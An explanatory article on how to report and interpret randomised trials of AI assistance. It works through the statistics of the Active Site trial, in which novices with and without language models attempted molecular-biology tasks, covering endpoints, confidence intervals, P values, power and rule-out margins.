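# How to report uncertain results and intermediate steps in randomised trials of AI assistance

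## What is an uplift trial, and what do its numbers mean?

An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people achieve on a task. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose who may use the AI system, give everyone the same work and compare the results. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists with experience of such studies. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, in fields that included biology, cybersecurity, software engineering and medicine. Some researchers run these studies to find out whether AI makes workers more productive, while others, including the teams behind seven of the studies discussed, want to know whether it could help someone do harm. AI companies and governments increasingly draw on the results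 when deciding how to release and regulate AI systems.

If a task is so hard that hardly anyone in either group finishes it, comparing the number of finishers gives little information. In the Active Site trial, for example, only nine of 153 novices completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Researchers in this position often turn to partial progress, or to statistical models that combine several tasks, and these can suggest a benefit that the main comparison does not show. Judging how strong such evidence is requires a few terms, most of them from medical statistics.

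### The trouble with the word "uplift"

"Uplift" means improvement, but access to AI may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. Paskov and colleagues call the term a "misnomer" but keep it because policy circles have settled on it. They cite a trial of software developers by Becker and colleagues as one that found no increase in performance.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, avoids "uplift" as its main label for two reasons. First, the word implies an improvement, which according to the paper biases how researchers design, analyse and report their studies. Second, organisations use the word for different things. The UK AI Safety Institute has used it for help that an AI system might give to people with harmful aims, researchers at RAND for any gain in human performance, and OpenAI,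 which rarely uses the word, for differences between versions of a model. The paper prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. It suggests that researchers describe a study by its design, as a randomised trial of the effect of a named AI system on a named outcome, for a named population, against a named alternative. "Uplift" is still in common use, even though an uplift trial can find that AI assistance made the outcome worse.

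### Why researchers randomise people

Much AI evaluation involves no human participants. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which researchers score an AI system's answers. It is cheap to run and repeatable, but a high score shows only that the system can answer questions of that sort well, not what a person will achieve with its help. Hong and colleagues note that experts write many biology benchmarks in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, may not notice that an answer is wrong, and may lack the manual skill to act on a correct one. Paskov and colleagues say that benchmarks alone predict real-world impact poorly.

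Comparing people who already use AI with people who do not can mislead, because early adopters tend to be more skilled or motivated and might do better even if the AI system contributed nothing. Testing the same people before and after they get access can also mislead, because people improve with practice.

Random assignment deals with both problems. When chance decides who gets access, the two groups are alike on average in skill, motivation and all other traits, including those that nobody measured. They will still differ somewhat by luck, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences tend to be, and much of the arithmetic below is for that purpose.

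The groups in a trial are its "arms". People in the AI arm (also called the treatment or intervention arm) have access to the AI system, and people in the control arm do not. The results depend heavily on what the control arm has instead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, cites a RAND definition in which the comparison is with "status quo tools", such as internet search. The Active Site trial followed this pattern, giving both arms the internet and only the AI arm large language models. Its results therefore show what the models added to internet access, which may be much less than what they would add for people with no other tools.

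### Endpoints, and when researchers choose them

An endpoint is an outcome that researchers use to compare the arms, such as whether a participant finished the task. The primary endpoint is the one they name in advance as the test of the trial's main question, and they normally choose the number of participants with it in mind. A secondary endpoint is another outcome named in advance, which supports the primary endpoint but does not replace it. A post-hoc analysis is one that researchers choose after seeing some or all of the data.

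Trials single out one endpoint because testing many raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an AI system has no effect on anything, and researchers test twelve unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A team that could pick its main outcome after seeing the results could report an effect almost half the time. Registering the main outcome publicly before the trial starts keeps the team from choosing it to fit the results.

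A post-hoc analysis may be sensible if, for example, researchers discover during a trial that a task is far harder than they expected. But they choose the analysis partly based on the data, and a reader cannot easily tell how many other analyses they would have been willing to run. Hong and colleagues reported all three kinds. Their primary endpoint was completion of the main task sequence, their secondary endpoints were success on individual tasks, and their post-hoc analysis was a model that pooled the tasks.

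### What exactly the trial estimates

If one of 100 people in the AI arm drops out in the third week, should the researchers count her as having failed or leave her out?

If researchers count a participant who quits as a failure, they estimate the effect of *offering* people AI access, including any quitting and half-hearted use. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. If researchers leave her out, they compare only the people who stayed. This comparison is no longer fully random, though it sounds closer to the effect of using the system. People often quit because they find the work hard. If more of these people leave the control arm than the AI arm, those who remain in the control arm will be abler on average, and the AI system will look worse than it is.

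The quantity that a trial sets out to estimate is its estimand. A full definition covers the population, the treatment, the alternative, the outcome, and how the analysis handles dropouts and rule-breaking. Researchers should fix the estimand before they see the data, for the same reason they fix the primary endpoint. In the Active Site trial, the main analysis counted dropouts as non-completers, and a separate analysis covered only people who attended nearly every session. The two analyses estimate different quantities, so their results can differ without an arithmetic mistake in either.

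### One table, three ways to express the gap

The following numbers are invented. Two hundred people take part in a trial, half of them in each arm.

| Arm | Finished | Did not finish | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Without AI | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, here 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points. In statistics, "risk" means the probability of an outcome, good or bad. If the estimate is right, giving 100 people access to AI leads about ten more of them to finish.

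The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Here it is 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5, so people with AI were one and a half times as likely to finish. The ratio doesn't show how common success was without AI. Rates of 3% and 2% would also give 1.5, but the AI arm would then have one extra finisher per 100 people instead of ten.

The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. The odds of success are the number who finished divided by the number who did not, so they are 30/70 (about 0.43) with AI and 20/80 (0.25) without. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.71. The success rate rose by half, so this does not mean that people with AI were 71% more likely to finish. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare. For example, three finishers against two, out of 100 in each group, give a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 1.52. The two differ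 widely when success is common: with 90 finishers against 60, the risk ratio is still 1.5 but the odds ratio is 6. Odds ratios are still used largely because several standard statistical models produce them directly, including the one that Hong and colleagues used for partial progress.

### The confidence interval

Another 200 people would not have produced exactly 30 and 20. To see how far luck alone could have moved the risk difference, take its standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation:

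√(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points.

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points. A similar calculation on a logarithmic scale gives 0.92 to 2.46 for the risk ratio and 0.89 to 3.29 for the odds ratio. All three intervals include the value for no effect, which is 0 for the difference in percentage points and 1 for the two ratios.

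These are the effects reasonably compatible with the data under the statistical model. They include both a small loss and a doubling of the success rate. Values near the middle fit the data better than values near the ends.

The "95%" describes the method. If researchers repeated the same trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. This doesn't mean that the true effect in this trial has a 95% probability of lying between −2 and +22, though people often read it that way. Calculating that probability requires an additional input, described below. The interval also accounts only for chance variation. It would not be wider if people in the control arm were secretly using a chatbot.

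### The P value, and two ways to misread it

Calculating a P value starts with assuming a "null hypothesis", usually that the AI system makes no difference. In that case the best guess for the success rate in both arms is 25%, since 50 of the 200 people finished. With 100 people in each arm, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 percentage points in either direction. The observed gap of 10 points is 1.63 times that size. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur in about 10% of such trials, so P is about 0.10.

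By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when P is below 0.05, so this result is not significant. P depends somewhat on the test, so researchers should name the one they used. A one-sided test, which counts only gaps in favour of AI, gives about 0.05 here. The one-sided form of Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used, avoids the approximation and gives about 0.07.

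P values cause so much confusion that the American Statistical Association issued formal guidance on them in 2016, the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar) presents the guidance and its history. Two of the errors it covers matter especially for uplift trials.

P describes how unusual the data would be if the AI system made no difference. Because the calculation assumes no difference, P cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true. P = 0.10 therefore does not mean there is a 10% probability that the system makes no difference, or that chance alone produced the gap.

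The other mistake is to read a large P value as evidence that there is no effect. In the invented trial, the estimate of 10 points is halfway between 0 and 20, so a true gain of 20 points fits the data about as well as no gain. Concluding from P = 0.10 that "AI made no difference" is therefore no more justified than concluding that it doubled the success rate. P is also a poor guide to how large or important an effect is, because it depends heavily on the size of the trial. With 1,000 people in each arm and the same success rates of 30% and 20%, P would fall below one in a million, although the estimated effect would be the same.

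### Prior, posterior and credible interval

Most readers want to know how probable it is that AI helped, given the data. To calculate this with Bayesian statistics, the researcher has to state what was plausible before the data came in, as a probability distribution called the prior. A statistical model combines the prior with the data to produce the posterior, a probability distribution for the effect given the data.

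If we start with a prior that treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely in each arm, the data in the invented table give a posterior for the risk difference centred on just under 10 percentage points. About 95% of that posterior lies between −2 and +22 points, so this range is a 95% credible interval. Here one *may* say that the true effect lies inside the interval with 95% probability, if one accepts the prior and the model. The interval matches the confidence interval almost exactly because the prior carries so little information. The two can differ a good deal when data are scarce or the prior is strong.

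The probability of benefit is the share of the posterior above zero, which in this case is also about 95%. It comes from the same 50 finishers as the "not statistically significant" result but sounds far more encouraging, partly because it counts every gain, however small. The probability that AI adds at least five percentage points is about 79%.

A sceptic might think before the trial that AI probably makes little difference, and have a prior that puts 95% probability on effects between −10 and +10 points. Her posterior then centres on a gain of about 4 points, with a credible interval from roughly −4 to +12, and her probability of benefit is about 85%. The P value is still 0.10, because its calculation does not use a prior.

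## What did the Active Site trial test, and what did it find?

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work on five tasks in molecular biology. It randomly assigned 76 of them to a control arm that had only the internet, and 77 to an AI arm that also had language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Together the tasks model the laboratory work of reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used low-risk materials and were kept separate from one another. A co-author wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the question was whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks they could not otherwise do.

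### Who took part, and what help they had

The team recruited adults in and around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Their average age was about 24, and nearly nine in ten had studied science or engineering. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. The two arms were similar at the start, except that, by chance, 12 people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control arm. If a degree helps with this kind of work, this difference slightly favoured the AI arm.

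All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before randomisation, including those who then worked for eight weeks without one. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours), and participants attended 37 on average. They worked alone, without technical instruction from staff, and had to find their own protocols. They were not allowed to study for the tasks at home.

People in the control arm could use search engines, YouTube, research databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. In a survey taken when they finished or left the study, 65 of the 76 participants in this arm said they had never used a language model during the trial, and four said they had. The team has no answer from the other seven. That much use would make any true difference between the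 arms look smaller, but probably not by much.

The AI arm had the same internet access plus the models, which ran without safety classifiers (the filters companies use to catch dangerous requests). Participants used the models very unevenly. Two people withdrew within 48 hours without opening one, and 40% of the arm never uploaded an image to a model. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

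Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a coded identity. Two couriers, who took no part in the assessment or analysis, collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before handing them over. The statistician and data analysts were also blind to the assignments until "unblinding", when the team learned who had been in which arm.

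The trial cost $1.9 million, according to the co-author's account for METR. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board. The team says that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### The order of the tasks

Micropipetting was a warm-up task that participants had to pass, or spend ten days trying to pass, before starting any other. They could then work on cell culture and molecular cloning in parallel, dividing their time as they liked. Only participants who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. The team released RNA quantification at session 23 for logistical reasons, so nobody had more than 17 sessions for it.

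Someone who did not complete virus production may therefore have tried and failed, or may never have got past cell culture. The team acknowledges that the gates, the staggered release and the free choice of tasks prevent a clean estimate of AI's effect on any single task. Randomisation still supports comparing how many people in each arm completed a task within the eight weeks, as long as everyone randomised is counted. But that comparison cannot separate help with the task itself from help with reaching it.

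### The primary endpoint

The primary endpoint was completion of all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control arm. The risk difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9), and the risk ratio was 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62).

The one-sided P value is 0.759, which means that if AI access had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. P is this high because the AI arm did slightly worse. Serious harm from AI access would have pushed it even higher, so a one-sided test in this direction cannot detect harm.

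Few people had expected this result. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists for predictions before the data came in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without.

### The individual tasks

The secondary endpoints were success rates on individual tasks. The numbers of people in the table below are calculated from the percentages that Active Site published and the size of each arm.

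| Outcome | AI arm (77 people) | Control arm (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
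| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes a ratio of 1. The interval for cell culture comes closest to excluding 1. The two largest ratios, for virus production and RNA quantification, reflect differences of five and three people, respectively.

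Active Site says the individual tasks were better suited to detecting a difference because their success rates were closer to 50%. That is true of cell culture, but success on the last three tasks in the table ranged from 7% to 18%, and their intervals are wide for the same reason as the primary endpoint's.

Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, which affects how to read the ratio of 1.54. More people reached virus production in the AI arm (53) than in the control arm (42). Of those, 14 succeeded with AI (26%) and 9 without (21%), a ratio of about 1.23. This second comparison is not randomised, because AI access may have changed who succeeded at cell culture. Still, it suggests that a fair part of the apparent advantage in virus production arose in cell culture.

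### The milestones

The team also defined a milestone for each of the four later tasks, a partial result short of full success. These are the rates at which people reached them:

| Milestone in | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 (75%) | 49 (64%) | 1.17 (0.95 to 1.46) | 0.099 |
| Molecular cloning | 22 (29%) | 18 (24%) | 1.21 (0.71 to 2.06) | 0.307 |
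| Virus production | 10 (13%) | 10 (13%) | 0.99 (0.44 to 2.19) | 0.607 |
| RNA quantification | 14 (18%) | 7 (9%) | 1.97 (0.87 to 4.55) | 0.084 |

Three of the four ratios favour AI, but every interval again includes 1. In molecular cloning, the direction of the difference depends on the outcome, since more people in the AI arm reached the milestone (22 against 18) but fewer fully succeeded (12 against 14).

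In the AI arm, 14 people succeeded at virus production but only 10 reached its milestone, so at least four succeeded without reaching it, and the milestone is not a necessary halfway point. The mismatch may arise because the milestone and the success criterion use different measurements, and because the team lowered the success criterion after the study. The team also divided each task into finer procedural steps and analysed how quickly people succeeded, and those results point more consistently towards a benefit from AI.

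### Why the task rates do not predict the primary result

The observed risk ratio on the primary endpoint was 0.79, against the AI arm, which a reader might not expect from the task results alone. The AI arm did better on two of the three core tasks, and multiplying the three tasks' risk ratios (1.25 × 0.85 × 1.54) gives about 1.6 in favour of AI.

Multiplying looks natural, and Active Site itself writes that the chance of completing all three core tasks "is a product of the probability of success for each task". With the overall success rates in the table, that holds only if the tasks are independent, meaning that success at one says nothing about a person's chances at another. In that case the expected number of finishers would be:

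- AI arm: 77 × (53/77) × (12/77) × (14/77) ≈ 1.5 people
- Control arm: 76 × (42/76) × (14/76) × (9/76) ≈ 0.9 people

The actual numbers of finishers were four and five, a total of nine. If the expected total were about 2.4, nine or more people would finish in roughly one trial in a thousand. So the successes cluster in the same people.

Part of this clustering comes from the design. Everyone who succeeded at virus production had already succeeded at cell culture, so multiplying by the cell-culture rate counts that step twice. If we leave that rate out and assume only that cloning is independent of the other two steps, we expect about 2.2 finishers with AI and 1.7 without. These figures are closer to the actual counts but still too low in both arms, especially the control arm, where five of the nine people who succeeded at virus production also succeeded at cloning.

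The rest probably comes from ability, persistence and luck, since people whose early attempts worked had more time for everything else. There is some evidence that ability mattered. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with the odds nearly doubling for each standard deviation (odds ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.24 to 2.94). Prior biology experience made no visible difference within the narrow range that the team admitted.

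The primary endpoint therefore depends on the few people who could do all three tasks, while the task rates also reflect the many who could do one or two. AI access could help more people complete cell culture without increasing the number who completed all three tasks, if the people it helped then failed at cloning. It could also help the strongest participants complete all three while barely changing the success rate on any one task. A report on a trial like this needs to give the primary endpoint and the task rates separately, because readers can't work out either from the other.

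### Everyone randomised, or only those who kept coming

The results described so far come from the full analysis set, which includes all 153 people the team randomised. For supporting analyses, the team also defined a smaller per-protocol set of 128 people, 64 in each arm. It included participants who used the assigned resources at least once and either attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeeded at all five tasks before the end.

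For the primary endpoint the choice hardly matters. All nine finishers belong to both sets, and the risk ratio is 0.80 instead of 0.79. For cell culture it matters a good deal:

| Cell culture | AI arm | Control arm | Risk difference (95% confidence interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full analysis set | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Per-protocol set | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 17.2 points (1.5 to 31.8) | 0.025 |

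The second row is weak grounds for reporting the discovery of a significant effect, because the AI arm is ahead by 11 people in both rows. The per-protocol set leaves out 25 people, 21 of whom had not succeeded at cell culture, so the same 11-person lead is a larger share of a smaller group.

Attendance comes after randomisation and access to AI may affect it, so the arms of the per-protocol set are no longer strictly comparable. This could bias the comparison in either direction. If struggling participants keep coming because the chatbot keeps suggesting new things to try, the AI arm of the per-protocol set would retain more weak participants than the control arm, and the comparison would understate the benefit of AI. If they instead give up after following the chatbot's bad advice for two weeks, the AI arm would retain fewer weak participants, and the comparison would overstate the benefit.

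In this trial the damage is probably small. The arms lost similar numbers of people, 13 and 12, and two of those lost from each arm had succeeded at cell culture. An independent committee decided who qualified without knowing which arm each person was in. But the people lost from one arm may still have differed from those lost from the other. A smaller flaw is that the definition excuses poor attendance for anyone who succeeded at all five tasks, so membership depends partly on the outcome, although at most nine people could have qualified this way.

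The team did not adjust for testing several tasks, reasoning that each task reflects a distinct skill and that an adjustment would be too conservative. That reasoning is fair for a reader interested in one particular task from the outset, but much weaker for one who picks the smallest P value from the table, because five tasks and two analysis sets give several chances for a false positive. A report of the cell culture result should give P = 0.059 first, with 0.025 as a supporting result and a note on who was left out.

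### What changed along the way

The team registered the trial before it began, and registered a detailed statistical analysis plan after it started but before unblinding. Several things changed between the first registration and the final analysis.

| Change | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A looser micropipetting standard became enough to move on to other tasks | Day 2 | Few people were meeting the original standard |
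| The minimum yield for the molecular-cloning milestone fell to one fifth | Before anyone submitted a sample | The supplied kit could not produce more |
| GPT-5 joined the models on offer | 7 August 2025, session 28 | OpenAI released it |
| Claude Opus 4.1 joined the models on offer | 18 August 2025, session 35 | Anthropic released it |
| The success threshold for virus production fell to one fifth | After the study, before unblinding | Participants had received only small amounts of material |
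| Fisher's exact test replaced the two-proportion z-test | In the analysis plan, before unblinding | There were too few finishers for the z-test's approximation |

All six came before unblinding.

The lower threshold for virus production deserves the most attention because virus production is one of the three core tasks, so the change affects the primary endpoint. The team based the new threshold on what its own staff could achieve with the same materials, which is sensible. Nobody on the analysis side knew which arm was which, so nobody could choose a threshold to favour one. But the new criterion is still not the registered one, and readers should be able to see the number of finishers under both.

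The switch from a z-test to Fisher's test makes no practical difference to the primary endpoint, for which the z-test gives a P value of about 0.64. For cell culture, the z-test without a continuity correction gives about 0.04, below the conventional threshold of 0.05, whereas Fisher's test gives 0.059. The team switched because the primary endpoint had too few successes, a reason that did not really apply to cell culture, where 95 people succeeded. The switch made the most promising secondary result non-significant, which counts against any suspicion that the team was hunting for significance. It is also a good reason not to base a headline on which side of 0.05 that result falls.

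Four frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to the account for METR. Participants had GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so they did most of the work with older systems. The estimate is for access to whatever these three companies offered over one summer, and it can't be attributed to any single model.

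## What does a primary result without a significant difference rule out?

In the Active Site trial, four of 77 novices with AI and five of 76 without it completed all three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that AI made no difference. Inferring no difference from such a result is an old mistake in medicine, where researchers often call a trial without a significant difference "negative". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected that the word implies proof of no difference, when usually the trial has only failed to find one.

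Altman and Bland describe a trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect on mortality, but a combined analysis of all 24 found a 22% reduction. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because most of the individual trials had not found a significant effect.

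Some researchers continued to treat non-significant results as evidence of no effect. The editorial *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Alderson, 2004) asked researchers to report uncertain results clearly. In reply, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) described a new trial that had declared an operation on children's adenoids ineffective against ear infections. The trial's confidence interval included an absolute risk reduction of 18%. This was less than the 25% reduction the trial was designed to detect, but it could still matter a great deal to patients.

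### The primary interval on two scales

The 95% confidence interval for the risk difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with about ten fewer to seven more finishers for every 100 novices given access to AI.

The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the completion rate with AI could be from about a quarter of the control rate to 2.6 times it. This interval and the "seven more per 100" come from the same nine finishers, but the ratio sounds much less certain because, when few people succeed, a small change in percentage points is a large change in the ratio. Reporting only one scale will make the result look either more or less conclusive than it is.

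Multiplying the observed control rate of 6.6% by 2.62 is the wrong way to combine the scales. It gives about 17%, a gain of nearly 11 points, which the first interval excludes. The two intervals are compatible because the true control rate may differ from 6.6%. For example, true rates of 4% without AI and 10% with it would give a ratio of 2.5 and a difference of six points, each inside its interval.

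Each arm's completion rate also has its own confidence interval. By the Wilson method, which Hong and colleagues used for single proportions, the interval is 2.8% to 14.5% without AI and 2.0% to 12.6% with it. The upper limit for the AI arm may be the most useful number in the trial for someone assessing risk, because it means that probably no more than about one in eight novices like these could complete the core tasks in the time allowed, even with mid-2025 models.

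Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 times for the average novice's uplift. This matches the range from the team's post-hoc Bayesian model. Because it directly follows the completion rates of 5% and 7%, readers could mistake it for the primary endpoint's interval, which is much wider.

The same summary says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair. Given nine finishers in total, a split of four with AI and five without is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds of finishing, and about six times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it triples them. So the trial is weak evidence against a doubling and moderate evidence against a tripling. A result without a significant difference is evidence against an effect only to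 the extent that the trial would have produced different data if the effect were real.

### The floor effect

A floor effect occurs when success is so rare in both groups that a trial can hardly detect a difference between them. With five finishers in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13, about 2.6 times as many, for a significant result. Twelve would have given a P value of 0.064.

The team had planned for much higher rates. Its sample-size calculation assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, which required about 75 people per arm. Those totals came from assumptions about each task:

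| Task | Assumed, without AI | Assumed, with AI | Observed, without AI | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 7% | 5% |

The control arm's 55% in cell culture is close to the 53% in Hong and colleagues' own calculation, although they write that cell culture turned out much easier than they had anticipated. The shortfall came from cloning and virus production. The team had expected AI to help most with cloning, the one core task on which the AI arm did slightly worse.

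The median forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues were more cautious, at 12% and 27%. If they had been right, a trial of this size would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of a significant result. The plan and the forecasts were both reasonable grounds for running the trial, but they greatly overestimated how many novices would finish.

A trial with a floor effect can still rule out a large gain. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% by the planned 21.6 points, to about 28%, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. But the floor makes it impossible to distinguish no effect from a gain of a few points, which could double a base rate of 6.6%.

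### How large a trial would have been enough?

The power of a trial is the probability that it gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated the power using the control arm's completion rate of 6.6%, and found about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to completion rates of about 12% and 17% with AI. So if AI access had doubled the odds of finishing, nearly two out of three such trials would not have given a significant result.

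Even these figures may be too high. With Fisher's exact test, which is conservative when counts are small, the power is about 24% for an odds ratio of 2 and 59% for an odds ratio of 3. The figures also treat the control rate as known, but its interval runs from 2.8% to 14.5%. Over that range, the power for an odds ratio of 2 varies from about 20% to 50%, by a standard approximation.

To see how many people a better trial would need, suppose the true control rate is 6.6% and researchers want to detect a doubling to 13.2%, with 90% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is:

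n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and 1.282 from the 90% power. The required sample is 8.57 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066², or about 350 people per arm. With Fisher's test it is closer to 380. The Active Site trial had 77 people in one arm and 76 in the other. A trial of 700 people would be expensive, so making the tasks easier or giving participants more time may be better than recruiting more people. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials, or larger pilot studies to estimate the base rate better beforehand.

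These calculations concern effects chosen because they would matter, such as a doubling. Researchers sometimes calculate power for the observed effect instead, but this adds nothing to the P value because, for a given test, observed power follows almost directly from P. A result exactly at the significance threshold has an observed power of about 50%, and every non-significant result has less. Every non-significant trial is therefore underpowered for its observed effect, including a huge trial that measured a tiny effect precisely. For the Active Site primary endpoint, where the AI arm did slightly worse, the observed power is about 2%, which only restates the P value of 0.759.

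Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake by choosing the odds ratios themselves and taking the base rate from the data. Still, power is mainly useful for planning a trial. Once the data are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects the trial can rule out, because it uses the result as well as the sample size.

### What a one-sided test cannot show

The team's one-sided test could not detect harm from AI access, however large. If the same five people in the control arm had finished but nobody in the AI arm had, the P value would have been 1. A test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.03, which many researchers would report as a sign that AI access made people worse at the tasks. A team that chooses a one-sided test for benefit cannot use it to claim harm, and should not switch direction after seeing the data.

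The one-sided test was defensible because the worry behind the trial was that AI might help. But a large one-sided P value does not show that AI gives no help, since a trial with three people in each arm would very likely produce one. Readers need the two-sided interval to assess harm or to see how much benefit remains possible.

### Rule-out margins

Researchers testing a new drug ordinarily presume that it does not work until the data show otherwise. This protects patients, because a small or careless trial usually leaves the drug unapproved. In a trial of a possible hazard, the same presumption of no effect means that a small or careless trial leaves people reassured. Altman and Bland made this point about public health in 1995, with examples such as pesticide residues in drinking water and the transmission of BSE from cows. They accepted that doctors should usually wait for positive evidence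 before adopting a treatment, but questioned whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction when the public is at risk.

If AI could help novices do dangerous laboratory work, missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm, although false alarms can lead to restrictions on AI systems that get in the way of legitimate researchers. The Active Site trial limited the risk of a false alarm to 5%, but its risk of missing a doubling of the odds turned out to be over 60%. A non-significant result from a test with those error rates should not reassure anyone worried about a doubling.

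Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials to try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a fixed amount, called the margin. They use equivalence trials to try to show that two treatments differ by less than the margin in either direction. The equivalent in an uplift trial about a hazard is a rule-out margin, an effect size fixed in advance that the trial must exclude before its result counts as reassuring. The researchers start by assuming that AI access raises the success rate by at least the margin, and they drop this assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin.

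Suppose the margin is five percentage points. The Active Site interval extends to +6.9, so the trial has not ruled out a five-point gain and the question remains open. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people finished in both arms, a trial would need about 420 people per arm to have a 90% chance of excluding a five-point gain at a one-sided 5% level. Under this approach, a trial that is too small is reported as inconclusive rather than as finding no effect.

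A weakness of rule-out tests is that anything that makes the arms more alike helps them succeed. If people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot, or people in the AI arm never open one, the estimate moves towards zero and the trial may appear to exclude an effect that proper use would produce. Researchers who want to claim they have ruled out an effect therefore have to show that participants used the AI system competently.

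Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It added protections against the model's use in weapons development because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training do this, although it had not shown that the model did help them.

### What size of effect would matter?

Choosing the margin is harder. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. The study by Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute connects trial results to a judgment of risk. Its 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They estimated the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage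 in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%.

The researchers also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of the AI arm completed the core tasks and still only 5% of the control arm did. The median estimate of outbreak risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. These are opinions about a hypothetical result, but they suggest that people who think about the subject would consider a gain of 20 points important.

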